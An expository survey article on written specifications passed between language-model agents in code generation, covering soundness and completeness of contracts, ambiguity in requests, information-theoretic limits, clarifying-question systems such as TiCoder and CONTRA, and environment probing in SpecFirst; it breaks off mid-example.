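# Structured specifications as contracts between language-model agents

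## What a specification between two language models is

In software engineering, a specification is a written statement of what a program must do. Someone writes it in human-readable form before the code, and the programmer works from it. In many current systems, language models do both jobs. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it can write source code because its training text included so much code. One model turns a user's request into a specification, and a second model, or sometimes an ordinary program such as a compiler, turns the specification into code. The specification then serves as a contract that one component must satisfy and another may rely on.

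Systems work this way because requests are poor descriptions of programs. The user's intent is everything the finished program should do, including anything the user never put into words. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap, and argues that language models have widened it because they produce code faster than people can review it. A specification lets the user and the system narrow that gap before any code exists, though the specification can also be wrong.

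Most of these systems consist of agents. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with added components for planning, memory, the use of outside tools such as compilers, and reflection, in which the agent examines and corrects its own output. One agent can do a whole job, or several can divide it by role. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division for writing code, which has a planner, a coder and a tester. The planner breaks the request into requirements and logical steps, the coder writes a program from them, and the tester runs test cases and reports any failure to the coder, until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The planner is the specification writer and the coder is the coding model. Often the same underlying model plays every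 role under different instructions, so the "two language models" may be the same model.

### The pipeline in symbols

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, write the process in two lines. Let x be the request, p the specification and c the code. Then

```
p ~ M_P(p | x)
c ~ M_C(c | x, p)
```

M_P is the specification writer and M_C the coding model. The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and the bar means "given". A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and the system draws from that distribution, so the same request can yield different specifications on different runs. Wang and colleagues drew three specifications for each programming problem and gave the same three to every coding model, so that differences between coding models could not come from some models happening to receive better specifications.

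Their specifications were short numbered plans. The planner was told to write a plan that another programmer could implement directly, to preserve the required behaviour, edge cases and output format, and to leave out code, alternatives and thinking aloud. Such a plan mixes what the program must do with how it should do it. Other systems use different forms, from typed lists of fields to logical formulas, but the two lines describe them all.

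Putting the lines together gives the probability that the whole system produces a particular program:

```
Pr(c | x) = Σ_p  M_P(p | x) · M_C(c | x, p)
```

The sum runs over every specification the writer might produce. Without a specification, the probability would be M_C(c | x). A specification therefore helps to the extent that it moves the coding model's probability onto programs the user would accept, and harms when it moves probability away from them.

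The coding model receives the request x as well as the specification p. If the writer drops a requirement, the coding model may still find it in x, but it may also follow x where the two texts disagree. If a system passes on only p, the coding model can't recover a dropped requirement from the request, but responsibility for errors is easier to assign. The user's intent appears in neither line of the notation. Both models work from the user's words, so any part of the intent that the user didn't express has to come from somewhere else.

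### Ambiguity, omission and rewording

Lahiri illustrates the gap with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers, which has two natural readings. For the input `[1,2,3,2,4]`, keeping one copy of each number gives `[1,2,3,4]`, while dropping every number that occurs more than once gives `[1,3,4]`. The example comes from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), which took it from HumanEval, a widely used set of small programming problems. The intended answer there was `[1,3,4]`, but a typical model writes the program that keeps one copy of each number.

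A specification writer can also misinterpret the task. Lahiri (2024), *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, includes a formal specification that GPT-4 wrote for this same task. It described the keep-one-copy function, but the task called for the other one. A coding model that followed the specification exactly would have produced a program that was wrong but appeared correct when checked against the specification.

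*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a request as ambiguous when two of its plausible interpretations lead to programs that return different outputs on at least one input. This definition excludes the many cases in which a sentence is loosely worded but every reasonable reading gives the same program.

Underspecification is a different defect, in which the request leaves a detail open but no word in it has two meanings. The request to remove duplicates does not settle whether the remaining numbers must keep their original order. The version that Yang and colleagues use fixes the order but leaves the meaning of "duplicates" unclear, so either defect can occur without the other. An ambiguity needs a choice between readings, but an open detail may need nothing at all. The user may be happy with any order, in which case a specification that requires a particular one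 adds a requirement the user didn't have.

Papers differ on how ambiguity relates to underspecification. Yang and colleagues count omitted detail as a type of ambiguity, which they call vagueness. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) instead treats ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory requests as types of underspecification. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the two terms and reserves "underspecification" for missing information without which the agent cannot succeed, as when a user asks for work on "the latest dataset" and several exist.

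Some evidence supports separating ambiguous information from missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working from deficient task descriptions, tests the two as separate conditions. With a constraint removed entirely, agents completed 5.2 percentage points more tasks than with an ambiguous one, but all of those completed runs failed the constraint checks. Pu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on altered tasks and found what looks like the opposite. Vague wording such as "the file" often led to confident wrong guesses, while deleting the information outright could let an agent notice the gap and ask. The two results are probably compatible. An agent can't proceed without a file name, so it has a reason to notice the gap, but it can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

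Sampling a model's answers to the same request can reveal that the request is ambiguous, but it can also miss the ambiguity. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) describes sampling many programs, grouping those that behave alike, and treating more than one group as a sign of ambiguity. Yang and colleagues found some support for this with GPT-4, a model from 2023. On clear HumanEval tasks, 14% of pairs of its answers differed on at least one test, compared with 28% on ambiguous versions. But when Richter and Papadakis repeatedly sampled Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, they found that the models often kept to one wrong reading. This happened on over 3% of HumanEval tasks, over 10% of tasks in MBPP (a similar set of beginner problems) and 32% of those in the harder LiveCodeBench, all of which researchers had assumed to be clear.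 The rate passed 50% on versions of MBPP that they had deliberately made less clear. One task asked for a function that returns the maximum of a list containing integers, decimals and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers always returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer.

Rewording differs from both of these defects because it leaves the meaning unchanged. "Return the n-th Fibonacci number" and "give back the n-th number in the Fibonacci sequence" ask for the same program on any reading. Lyu and colleagues report that PairCoder, a system with planning and coding agents, solved the problem in one phrasing but got an edge case wrong in the other. When rewording changes the output, the fault lies in the system, and asking the user what they meant would not fix it.

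### Soundness and completeness

To say how good a specification is, it helps to think of it as a filter on programs. Let A be the set of programs the user would accept, and S the set of programs the specification allows. Two properties follow:

```
sound:     A ⊆ S     (the specification rejects no program the user would accept)
complete:  S ⊆ A     (it rejects every program the user would not accept)
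```

A specification with both properties has S = A, so any program that satisfies it is one the user wants. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems with formal specifications, requires both properties: all correct code must satisfy the specification, and all code that satisfies it must be correct. It also requires that the specification not dictate an implementation strategy without reason. This is a practical side of soundness, since a specification that demands one algorithm excludes acceptable programs that use another.

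For a single function, S can be defined by a contract. In the style of Verus, a tool for proving things about Rust programs, a contract has a `requires` clause and an `ensures` clause. The `requires` clause is the precondition P, which states what inputs the function must handle. The `ensures` clause is the postcondition Q, which must be true of the output when the function returns. A program c belongs to S when Q(i, c(i)) holds for every input i that satisfies P.

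Neither soundness nor completeness is enough alone. The postcondition `true` holds of any output, so S contains every program and the specification is sound but useless. The postcondition `false` holds of no output, so S is empty for any function that has to handle at least one input. That specification is complete, because the empty set is a subset of every set, but it is also useless. Preconditions can go wrong in the same way. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VerusEval* that a precondition no input can meet lets any program pass verification.

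Some papers swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) calls a specification sound when it admits only correct programs and complete when it admits all of them, and *VerusEval* does the same. This usage is reasonable, since they test the specification against a reference specification that they treat as the truth. *SpecRL* (2026) uses the words as defined above but replaces A with the behaviour of an existing program, so a specification can get full marks for describing a program exactly, including its bugs.

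Because A exists only in the user's head, Lahiri replaced it with tests in 2024. Let T be a set of pairs (i, o), each an input with its correct output. A postcondition is sound with respect to T if it holds on every pair. To measure completeness, we mutate the pairs by keeping each input i and changing its output o to a different value o′. The completeness score is the fraction of mutated pairs that the postcondition rejects. Neither check needs a program, so a system can run both before the coding model starts.

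Errors in the tests cause errors in the checks. When Lahiri ran the checks on specifications from an existing collection, a few good specifications failed the soundness check because of copying errors in the tests, one of which gave the cube of 5 as 25. Mutation can also produce acceptable outputs, since more than one answer may be right, so even a complete specification can score below 1. The score also counts only the wrong outputs that the mutation procedure generates.

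### Two examples worked through

A user who asks to remove duplicates and wants `[1,3,4]` wants the numbers that occur exactly once in the input list. Lahiri captures this with two assertions, which are statements that the computer can evaluate while the program runs. The first, written in Python as `all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)`, requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input. The second requires that the result contain all such numbers.

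On the input `[1,2,3,2,4]`, the assertions distinguish between the two readings of the user's request. The output `[1,2,3,4]` fails "only singles" because 2 occurs twice in the input, while `[1,3,4]` passes both assertions. An empty list would pass "only singles", since it contains nothing that could break the rule, but it fails "all singles". Adding "all singles" therefore improves on the postcondition that Endres and colleagues present as correct, which GPT-4 wrote and which consists of "only singles" alone. A function that always returned an empty list would satisfy that postcondition. GPT-4's postcondition for the other reading was even looser. It compared only the number of distinct values in the input and the result, so it accepted `[1,2,3,4]` but would also accept the unchanged input or `[7,8,9,10]`.

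Lahiri's two assertions still accept some wrong programs. The output `[1,1,3,4]` passes because every number in it is a single and no single is missing. Neither assertion limits how often a number may appear in the result, so a function meant to remove duplicates can add one and still satisfy its specification. The outputs `[4,3,1]` and `[3,1,4]` also pass, because neither assertion constrains order. The assertions remove the ambiguity in the request, since no program that follows the wrong reading satisfies them, but they are incomplete.

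The mutation test could have found only part of this problem, and only by luck. Lahiri's 2024 implementation mutates an array by dropping an element or inserting a random value. Dropping a number from `[1,3,4]` violates "all singles", and inserting a 9 violates "only singles". Only inserting another 1, 3 or 4 exposes the missing rule about duplicates, and that may not happen with five mutants per test. The procedure never reorders elements, so it cannot detect a missing rule about order however often it runs.

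The repeated number is easy to fix with an assertion that the result's length equals the number of singles, which makes `[1,1,3,4]` fail. Order is harder because the right fix depends on the user, and the request doesn't specify whether order matters. If it does, the specification needs an assertion that the singles appear in the same order as in the input, which leaves only one valid output for each input. If it doesn't, that assertion makes the specification unsound, since it rejects programs the user would have accepted.

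The second example is a function that returns the common elements of two arrays. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against a formal specification for all inputs. The specification's two clauses require that every element of the result appear in both arrays and that no element appear in the result twice. Human reviewers labelled the specification strong, and on a quick reading it seems to define the function.

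Lahiri tested it on the arrays `[3,4,5,6]` and `[5,7,4,10]`, whose common elements are 4 and 5. The mutated output `[6]` correctly failed, because 6 is missing from the second array, but `[4]` and `[5]` each passed, and the specification scored 0.6. They passed because the clause is an implication, which says that if a value is in the result, then it is in both arrays. The user also needs the converse, that a value in both arrays is in the result. Replacing the implication with a bi-implication ("if and only if") makes `[4]` and `[5]` both fail. The original specification also allows the empty list for any two arrays, so a verifier would correctly accept a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list.

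Of the 64 specifications that Lahiri's tool could process, at least three that reviewers had labelled strong turned out to be weaker than they should have been. In a similar but larger check, Xie and colleagues later converted about 85% of their postconditions into runnable programs, tested them on deliberately wrong outputs, and found 60 that were incomplete, even though people had already reviewed them. One belonged to a function that returns the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 if the value is absent. The postcondition did not rule out positions below −1, so it accepted `[-9,-8]`. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues describe a function that has to return a shortest list from a collection. Its contract fixed the length of the result but did not require the result to come from the collection, so for a collection of `[1,2]` and `[3]`, it would allow `[9]`.

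The clauses in these specifications are true, but each specification is incomplete because it lacks one more. This kind of error is hard to find through ordinary use because every correct program still passes. An unsound specification is easier to notice, since some correct program will fail it and somebody will ask why. Incompleteness shows only when a wrong program happens to be checked or when someone deliberately tests the specification with wrong outputs. In larger tasks, a specification can have a coarser version of this fault, covering one part of the required behaviour and omitting the rest. SWE-Proof measures this under the name "faithfulness".

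### Where the idea comes from

Most of this predates language models. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, have long used an intermediate representation, a form between the source code and the executable output. Guan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NormCode*, mention the best-known one, that of the LLVM compiler project, which abstracts away the details of particular machines so that optimisations need not depend on the source language. They say a good intermediate representation captures all the essential information and lets other programs transform it without loss of meaning. Wang and colleagues use the same term for the plans that pass between their planner and coder. But a specification in English lacks the defined meanings that instructions in a compiler's intermediate representation have, and that each step of translation is supposed to preserve.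 Both the model that writes the specification and the model that receives it can get it wrong.

The idea that a specification should control what each side knows comes from David Parnas. In *A Technique for Software Module Specification with Examples* (1972), he held that the specification of a module, a separately written part of a program, should give its users all the information they need to use it correctly, give its implementer all the information needed to build it, and give neither anything more. This limit matters because if other programmers cannot see how a module works inside, their code cannot come to depend on those details, and the implementer stays free to change them.

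Bertrand Meyer added the notion of obligation with design by contract, which he built into the programming language Eiffel in the 1980s. The code that calls a routine must meet the routine's precondition. If it does, the routine must satisfy its postcondition, and if it does not, the routine has no obligation. When a program fails, the broken clause shows which side is at fault. The `requires` and `ensures` clauses of Verus and Dafny come directly from this idea. This way of assigning blame is attractive when both sides are language models because, when a program is wrong, it is otherwise unclear whether the specification writer misread the request or the coding model misread the specification.

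MetaGPT (2023) applied the pattern to agents. Lyu and colleagues count it among the earliest multi-agent frameworks for writing software. Its five agents took the roles of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester in a small software company. They passed structured documents from one role to the next instead of conversing freely. A requirements document came first, then a design with its interfaces, then a list of tasks, and the engineer wrote code from these. The documents were readable and had a fixed layout, but they were mostly prose and diagrams, and none contained a contract in Meyer's sense, with clauses that a machine could check.

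### The case for specifications, as premises

The argument for putting a specification between two models is that the user will get an acceptable program more often than if one model wrote code directly from the request. That conclusion depends on several premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The specification carries the right information. It has to give the coding model something useful that the model would not have worked out from the request anyway.

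2. Its form excludes wrong programs. "Handle duplicates sensibly" excludes almost nothing, "only singles" excludes a good deal, and the bi-implication excludes more than the implication did.

3. The coding model follows it. In the notation above, M_C(c | x, p) must put most of its probability on programs inside S, including where p disagrees with the model's habits or with the wording of x.

4. Something catches violations. A good check can make up for a coding model that follows instructions badly, because the system can discard the failed program and try again. It can catch only what the specification excludes.

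5. The specification matches the intent. If the writer chose the wrong reading of "duplicates", a more obedient coding model and a stricter verifier make the wrong result more certain.

6. It stays current. Users change their minds and programmers edit code, and a specification that was both sound and complete when the model wrote it can end up describing a program that nobody has or wants any more.

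## Where the information in a specification comes from

The first premise in the case for specifications is that they carry the right information. A specification writer that reads only the request can draw on the user's wording, what it learned in training about programs and the people who ask for them, and chance. None of these supplies a fact about this particular user that the request left out.

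### The information argument

Let u be the user's intent, and keep x for the request and p for the specification. The mutual information I(a; b) measures, in bits, how far learning b reduces uncertainty about a on average. The writer draws p from M_P(p | x), a distribution that depends on the intent only through the request. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then gives

```
I(u; p)    ≤  I(u; x)     the coding model reads only the specification
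I(u; x, p) =  I(u; x)     the coding model reads both texts
```

A specification written from the request alone carries no more information about the intent than the request does, so a coding model that already has the request gains no information from it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to messages between agents. They prove that the best possible reader of the original context is at least as likely to guess the right answer as the best possible reader of the message. This is because anyone who holds the context can generate a message from it in the same way and then guess as the message's reader would, with the same probability of being right.

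They tested this on questions that require combining several facts, using Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama and Gemini 2.5. They compared a single agent with several multi-agent designs, including a planner followed by workers, and gave each the same budget of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model produces). The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest. The margins were often small. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct and the planner design 37.6%. The tasks were trivia rather than programming, so the experiment supports the general argument but doesn't settle whether it holds for code.

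The theorem compares ideal readers, which coding models are not. *PACE* (2026) lists two conditions for the bound to hold in practice: the total reasoning budget must be the same on both sides, and the single agent must reason as well over a long context as over a short one. A system can also get around the bound by giving its agents tools, since a tool may return information that was not in the request.

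### What a specification can add without new information

A specification can work out consequences. Under the "only singles" reading of the request to remove duplicates, the input `[2,2]` has to give an empty list. That follows from the reading, but a coding model might not think of it, and a specification that spells it out may prevent a bug. Ordinary mutual information gives no credit for this because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that drops the assumption:

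```
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)
```

V is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can reach when predicting Y after seeing X, and ∅ means seeing nothing. An encrypted message gives almost no usable information to a reader who cannot break the code, and decrypting it makes more information usable without adding any facts. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a related point with AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of its games and no human examples. A stronger model can help a weaker one by writing out information that the weaker model could not extract itself. When the same model writes and reads the specification, the gain has to come from the extra computation used for planning.

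A specification can also survive a long session better than the original material. Tran and Kiela model a reader who sees only a degraded version of the context, with parts masked or replaced. Their inequality compares the message with the full context, so for this reader it no longer guarantees that the single agent wins. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that heavy corruption of the context reversed the ranking in Tran and Kiela's experiments.

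*SpecFirst*, a 2026 study of agents that rebuild existing programs, describes an agent that had the information it needed but didn't use it. The agent, running GPT-5.5, was rebuilding gomplate, a tool for filling in text templates. At its fourth turn it received a full index of the tool's function groups, but over the remaining 25 turns it never mentioned six of those groups again. Its finished program left them out, and 126 tests failed. A short written list might have been enough to prevent the omission.

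Finally, a specification can fix one reading for everyone who works from it, which brings agreement but not necessarily correctness.

### An invented example with two readings

Suppose a request has two readings, A and B. Of the users who write it, 70% mean A and 30% mean B. Two agents each write one part of the program, and the program works only if both parts follow the user's reading. Each agent picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, independently of the user and of the other agent. These numbers are made up for illustration. The probability that both agents match the user is then:

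```
no specification:       0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3²  =  0.343 + 0.027  =  0.37
one sampled reading:    0.7 × 0.7  + 0.3 × 0.3   =  0.49  + 0.09   =  0.58
likelier reading:       0.7 × 1    + 0.3 × 0     =  0.70
after asking the user:  0.7 × 1    + 0.3 × 1     =  1
```

In the second line, a specification writer samples one reading and both agents follow it. The chance of a working program rises from 0.37 to 0.58, although each agent still matches what the user meant with probability 0.58, as before. The chance rises because the agents now always agree, whereas without the specification they agreed only 58% of the time. They also agree on a wrong reading more often, 42% of the time instead of 21%.

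Always choosing the likelier reading raises the figure to 0.70. This uses the odds better without adding information about the user, and users who meant B now never get the right program. The uncertainty about which reading the user meant is about 0.88 bits. Writing a specification from the request doesn't reduce it, but a truthful answer to one question would eliminate it.

The first gain disappears for a single coding model, because a sampled reading gives 0.58 with or without a specification. It also disappears if the agents would have agreed anyway. Richter and Papadakis found that models often keep to one wrong reading however many times they are sampled, and in such cases a shared specification has little disagreement to remove. The argument also fits SWE-Proof, where agents gained nothing from specifications they had written themselves. A specification that leaves out information can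 also do harm in practice. In StruSpec, another system that gives a coding model a contract, adding the contract lowered first-attempt success.

Sharing one reading also makes it less likely that either agent will match the user. The probability that at least one does is 0.79 if both write the whole program independently, but 0.58 if they share a sampled reading. If someone can recognise the right program among several, it is worth keeping the disagreement until that person has chosen.

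### Asking the user: TiCoder and ClarifyGPT

TiCoder, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2022, uses disagreement in just this way. It shows the user a concrete test and asks whether the program should pass it. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the procedure:

1. The model samples a set of candidate programs from the request and, separately, a set of candidate tests. Each test is an input with a guessed output.
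2. The system runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
3. It scores each test by how evenly the test splits the candidates.
4. It shows the user the highest-scoring test. The user answers pass, fail, or undefined, the last being for inputs the function doesn't have to handle.
5. After "pass", the system removes every program that gives a different output. After "fail", it removes every program that gives the output shown. After "undefined", it removes nothing.
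6. It repeats this up to a set number of questions, then returns the approved tests and the surviving programs.

If G⁺ is the set of remaining programs that pass test t and G⁻ the set that fail it, the score is

```
s(t) = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|)
```

A test that splits the candidate programs evenly scores 1, and a test on which they all agree scores 0. An even split is best because either answer removes about half the candidates.

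In one example, the user wants a function that accepts strings made of two lowercase sequences joined by an underscore, such as `aa_bb`. The model writes three programs. One wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start, one wrongly accepts longer chains such as `aa_bb_cc`, and one is correct. The model also writes three tests, two of them wrong. All three programs pass the correct test, which scores 0 because it cannot separate them. Each wrong test splits the programs two to one and scores 1/2. The useful questions are therefore about the wrong tests, and the user provides information by rejecting them. Before the user answers, ranking the programs by the number of tests they pass would put a wrong program first and the correct one last.

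In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the original TiCoder paper, the system needed an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval to reach a test that a simulated user would accept. Fakhoury and colleagues later studied 15 programmers, most of them PhD students and the rest from industry. In each of three small tasks, participants saw five programs, four faulty ones by GPT-3.5 and a correct one from MBPP, and had to pick the correct one or say that none was correct. With no help, they were right 40% of the time. They were right 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as pass or fail, and 64% when they had to type the expected output themselves, though the latter was not a statistically significant improvement over no help. Judging the tests did not make the tasks significantly slower, and participants reported less mental effort.

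The jump from 40% to 84% is large for such a small study, but the setup favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that would catch one or two of the faulty programs in each task, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to compare. They also gave participants a clear description of what the function should do. The study is therefore better evidence that tests help people recognise correct code than that they help people discover what they want.

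Users can also answer wrongly. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For `[1,2,4,6]` the right output is 0, and everyone who saw that answer in a test accepted it. Half of those who had to type the output wrote 3. A wrong answer like this makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so the probability of 1 in the invented example holds only if the user knows the answer and reads the question properly.

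*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead asks questions in words. It samples several programs for a request and treats the request as ambiguous if the programs behave differently. It then groups the programs that behave alike, shows the model one from each group, and has it write questions about the differences. The system flagged 140 of 427 MBPP problems as ambiguous. With answers from ten human participants, GPT-4's success rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. But the participants saw the problems' unit tests while answering, and the researchers also used unit tests to grade the code. The result shows that the missing information was valuable, but gives little evidence about whether ordinary users could have supplied it.

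### Clarifying questions in 2026

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents choose their questions. It retested ClarifyGPT's method on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 419 programming tasks with missing details and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. On average, only 17% of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a missing detail. Sampled programs may disagree because one of them has a bug, and in that case there is nothing to ask the user.

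CONTRA starts from the question instead of the disagreement. The model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already settles. For each remaining question, it writes three programs under each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs for an answer agree on it. CONTRA keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different stable outputs on some input. This is close to a direct test, one question at a time, of whether the request is ambiguous in the sense of having two readings with different behaviour.

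The share of useful questions rose to 45%. Telling the models to ask when necessary gave a similar share, 42%, but they asked so rarely that their questions covered only 19% of the missing details. Even CONTRA, the best method, covered only 38%.

Some missing details hurt an agent's performance more than others, and users can't supply all of them. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from reports of real software bugs and gave the shortened reports to an agent running Seed OSS 36B, an openly available model. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to hurt most, ahead of missing descriptions of the expected behaviour, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Users often could not answer questions about the program's internal state, such as what a cache manager was holding. The researchers also trained a small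 model to ask relevant, answerable questions. Its questions led to the same success rate as GPT-5's, but it asked an average of 3.0, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

The most direct test of the information argument comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*. They built 100 tasks from freelance software jobs on the platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, a second model that holds the full requirements. It then builds the software with no further contact. For two models they also measured success with no client at all and with the full requirements supplied at the start:

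| Model (October 2026) | No client | After questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Within each row, the model stays the same and only its information changes. Both models ran at their highest reasoning setting, so extended thinking did not make up for the missing facts. Some of those facts were probably mundane, such as how to start the program and what format its output should take. The tests relied on these details, and an agent could fail by guessing them differently. Even so, asking questions closed only 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

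Of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra had the best result after asking questions, at 67%. The agents also sometimes misunderstood the answers they received. When Li and colleagues quizzed them on requirements that the client had fully disclosed, 2.8% to 6.4% of the replies were wrong, depending on the model. Real clients would probably be less helpful than the simulated one, which knew every requirement and had its answers checked by a supervising model.

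### Probing the environment: SpecFirst

An agent can also learn by observation. The formal reason, set out in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), is that repeated reasoning over the same material cannot add information about the underlying evidence, but a step with fresh access to the evidence can. For code, that evidence might be an existing program, a database or a running service.

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on ProgramBench, a set of 200 real command-line programs including SQLite and FFmpeg. An agent gets a program's documentation and a copy that it can run but not look inside, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests compare the two programs. In SpecFirst, a specification agent first runs the original program and writes a specification of its behavior. A coding agent then receives the specification, the documentation and the original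 program, and writes the code. Both agents use the same model.

The specification agent looks for behaviour that documentation tends to leave out, using four patterns of probing:

- It tries inputs at the limits of what the program accepts, such as empty input or very long strings.
- It triggers errors on purpose and records the message and exit code, the number by which a program reports success or failure.
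- It combines options to see how they interact.
- It compares the outputs for similar inputs to work out details of format such as spacing and field order.

Chen and colleagues compared SpecFirst with a single agent that had the same documentation and program but no separate specification stage. They report gains of 6.9% to 21.3% in the average share of tests passed. These are relative gains. In percentage points the improvement was between 2.7 and 7.2:

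| Model | Single agent | SpecFirst | Relative gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.66% | 40.84% | 21.3% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.51% | 31.40% | 14.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | 59.02% | 65.14% | 10.4% | 130% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.09% | 41.78% | 6.9% | 51% |

All four gains were statistically significant, but they varied across tasks. With GPT-5.5, SpecFirst did better on 150 programs and worse on 38. The share of programs passing at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%.

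SpecFirst and the single agent did not use the same amount of computation. With GPT-5.5, one SpecFirst run cost more than two single-agent runs. Chen and colleagues reply that a higher turn limit would not have helped the single agent, because every run stopped by choice well short of 1,000 turns. That addresses the limit, but it doesn't show how a single agent would have done if told to keep probing before it wrote any code, or if it had made a second attempt and compared both against the original. The experiment shows that the whole procedure works better, but it can't separate the value of the written specification from the value of extra effort.

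Differences in probing partly explain the benefit. The specification agents exercised 55% to 58% of the lines of code in the original programs, while the single agents exercised 49% to 55%. SpecFirst therefore gathered more information, but the difference was modest, only about three percentage points for GPT-5.5. Some of the benefit may have come from keeping findings in a file that the coding agent could consult, as the gomplate case suggests.

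Having that file mattered more than how it was laid out. On 50 randomly chosen programs with GPT-5.4-mini, the single agent passed 55.9% of tests, and a free-form specification raised this to 60.7%. OpenSpec, a more formal layout of requirements and scenarios, reached 61.7%, and a plain document with six headings, such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases", reached 62.6%. The formats differ by less than two points, which is too little to rank them on a sample of this size.

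Chen and colleagues also examined 50 failed tests by hand to find where each had gone wrong:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Specification omits the behaviour | 10% |
| Specification describes it wrongly | 4% |
| Specification describes it too imprecisely | 26% |
| Specification is right, but the code departs from it | 52% |
| Problem in the test environment | 8% |

Faults in the specification account for 40% of these failures, and most of those faults are imprecision. In a typical case, the specification says that bad input causes an error but omits the exit code, so the coding agent has to guess. False statements are rare, as expected when the writer can check them against a running program. The 52% figure has a wide margin of error because it comes from only 50 cases, but it suggests that good information is often present but unused.

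ProgramBench is unusually favourable to probing because the original program defines what counts as correct. Few people who ask for new software already have a working copy. Probing is better suited to migrations and rewrites, where the old system can be tested, but the behaviour it reveals may include bugs the user wants removed.

### Making the remaining ambiguity explicit

A system with access to a user, documents and tools still has to decide which of them to consult. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose that the specification should force this decision. They describe turning a request into a typed object (a structured record with named fields) with four parts: the task, the sources the agent may rely on, the procedure it must follow, and what it has authority to do.

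Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The record requires arrival before the meeting starts and the same cabin class unless someone approves a change. It accepts the current travel policy and flight listings less than 15 minutes old. The agent may act alone on domestic trips if the fare rises by no more than 200, but must refer international trips to a person. If the new meeting time is missing, the record's entry is "ask".

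Armesto and Kolb say that this process moves ambiguity upward. The request is as incomplete as before, but the gap is now a visible empty field. The system must choose whether to ask the user, retrieve a document, run a simulation, escalate to someone with authority, or abstain. The right choice depends on the kind of gap. A stale policy document calls for retrieval, an unclear goal for a question, and a missing permission for escalation. They predict that when such gaps are large, closing them will help more than letting the model reason for longer.

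The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but the *SWE-Clar* results agree with it, at least for missing requirements. A harder problem is that an empty field can reveal a gap only if somebody thought to include the field. A record for removing duplicates that has no field for order will look complete, and the coding model will produce an order that nobody chose.

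## Forms of specification, from numbered plans to typed schemas

The second premise in the case for specifications is that their form rules out wrong programs. Forms differ in how much they rule out, who can read them, and whether a machine can check code against them.

Lahiri orders checkable specifications from partial to complete. Tests come first, followed by code contracts, which a computer evaluates while the program runs, and then logical contracts, which a verifier checks for all inputs. Domain-specific languages come last. These are small languages for one kind of task, from which a translator generates the code. Prose falls outside the range because no ordinary program can check code against it. But many specifications that pass between language models are prose, so it belongs in the comparison.

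### One task in several forms

*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille et al., 2026) presents one small component, a lending library, in many forms. This section uses a simpler version, in which the user wants a function `lend` that takes the number of copies of a book on the shelf and the number a reader requests. If the shelf holds enough copies, the function lends them. It returns whether the loan succeeded and how many copies remain.

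A numbered plan for this might read:

```
1. Compare the number requested with the number on the shelf.
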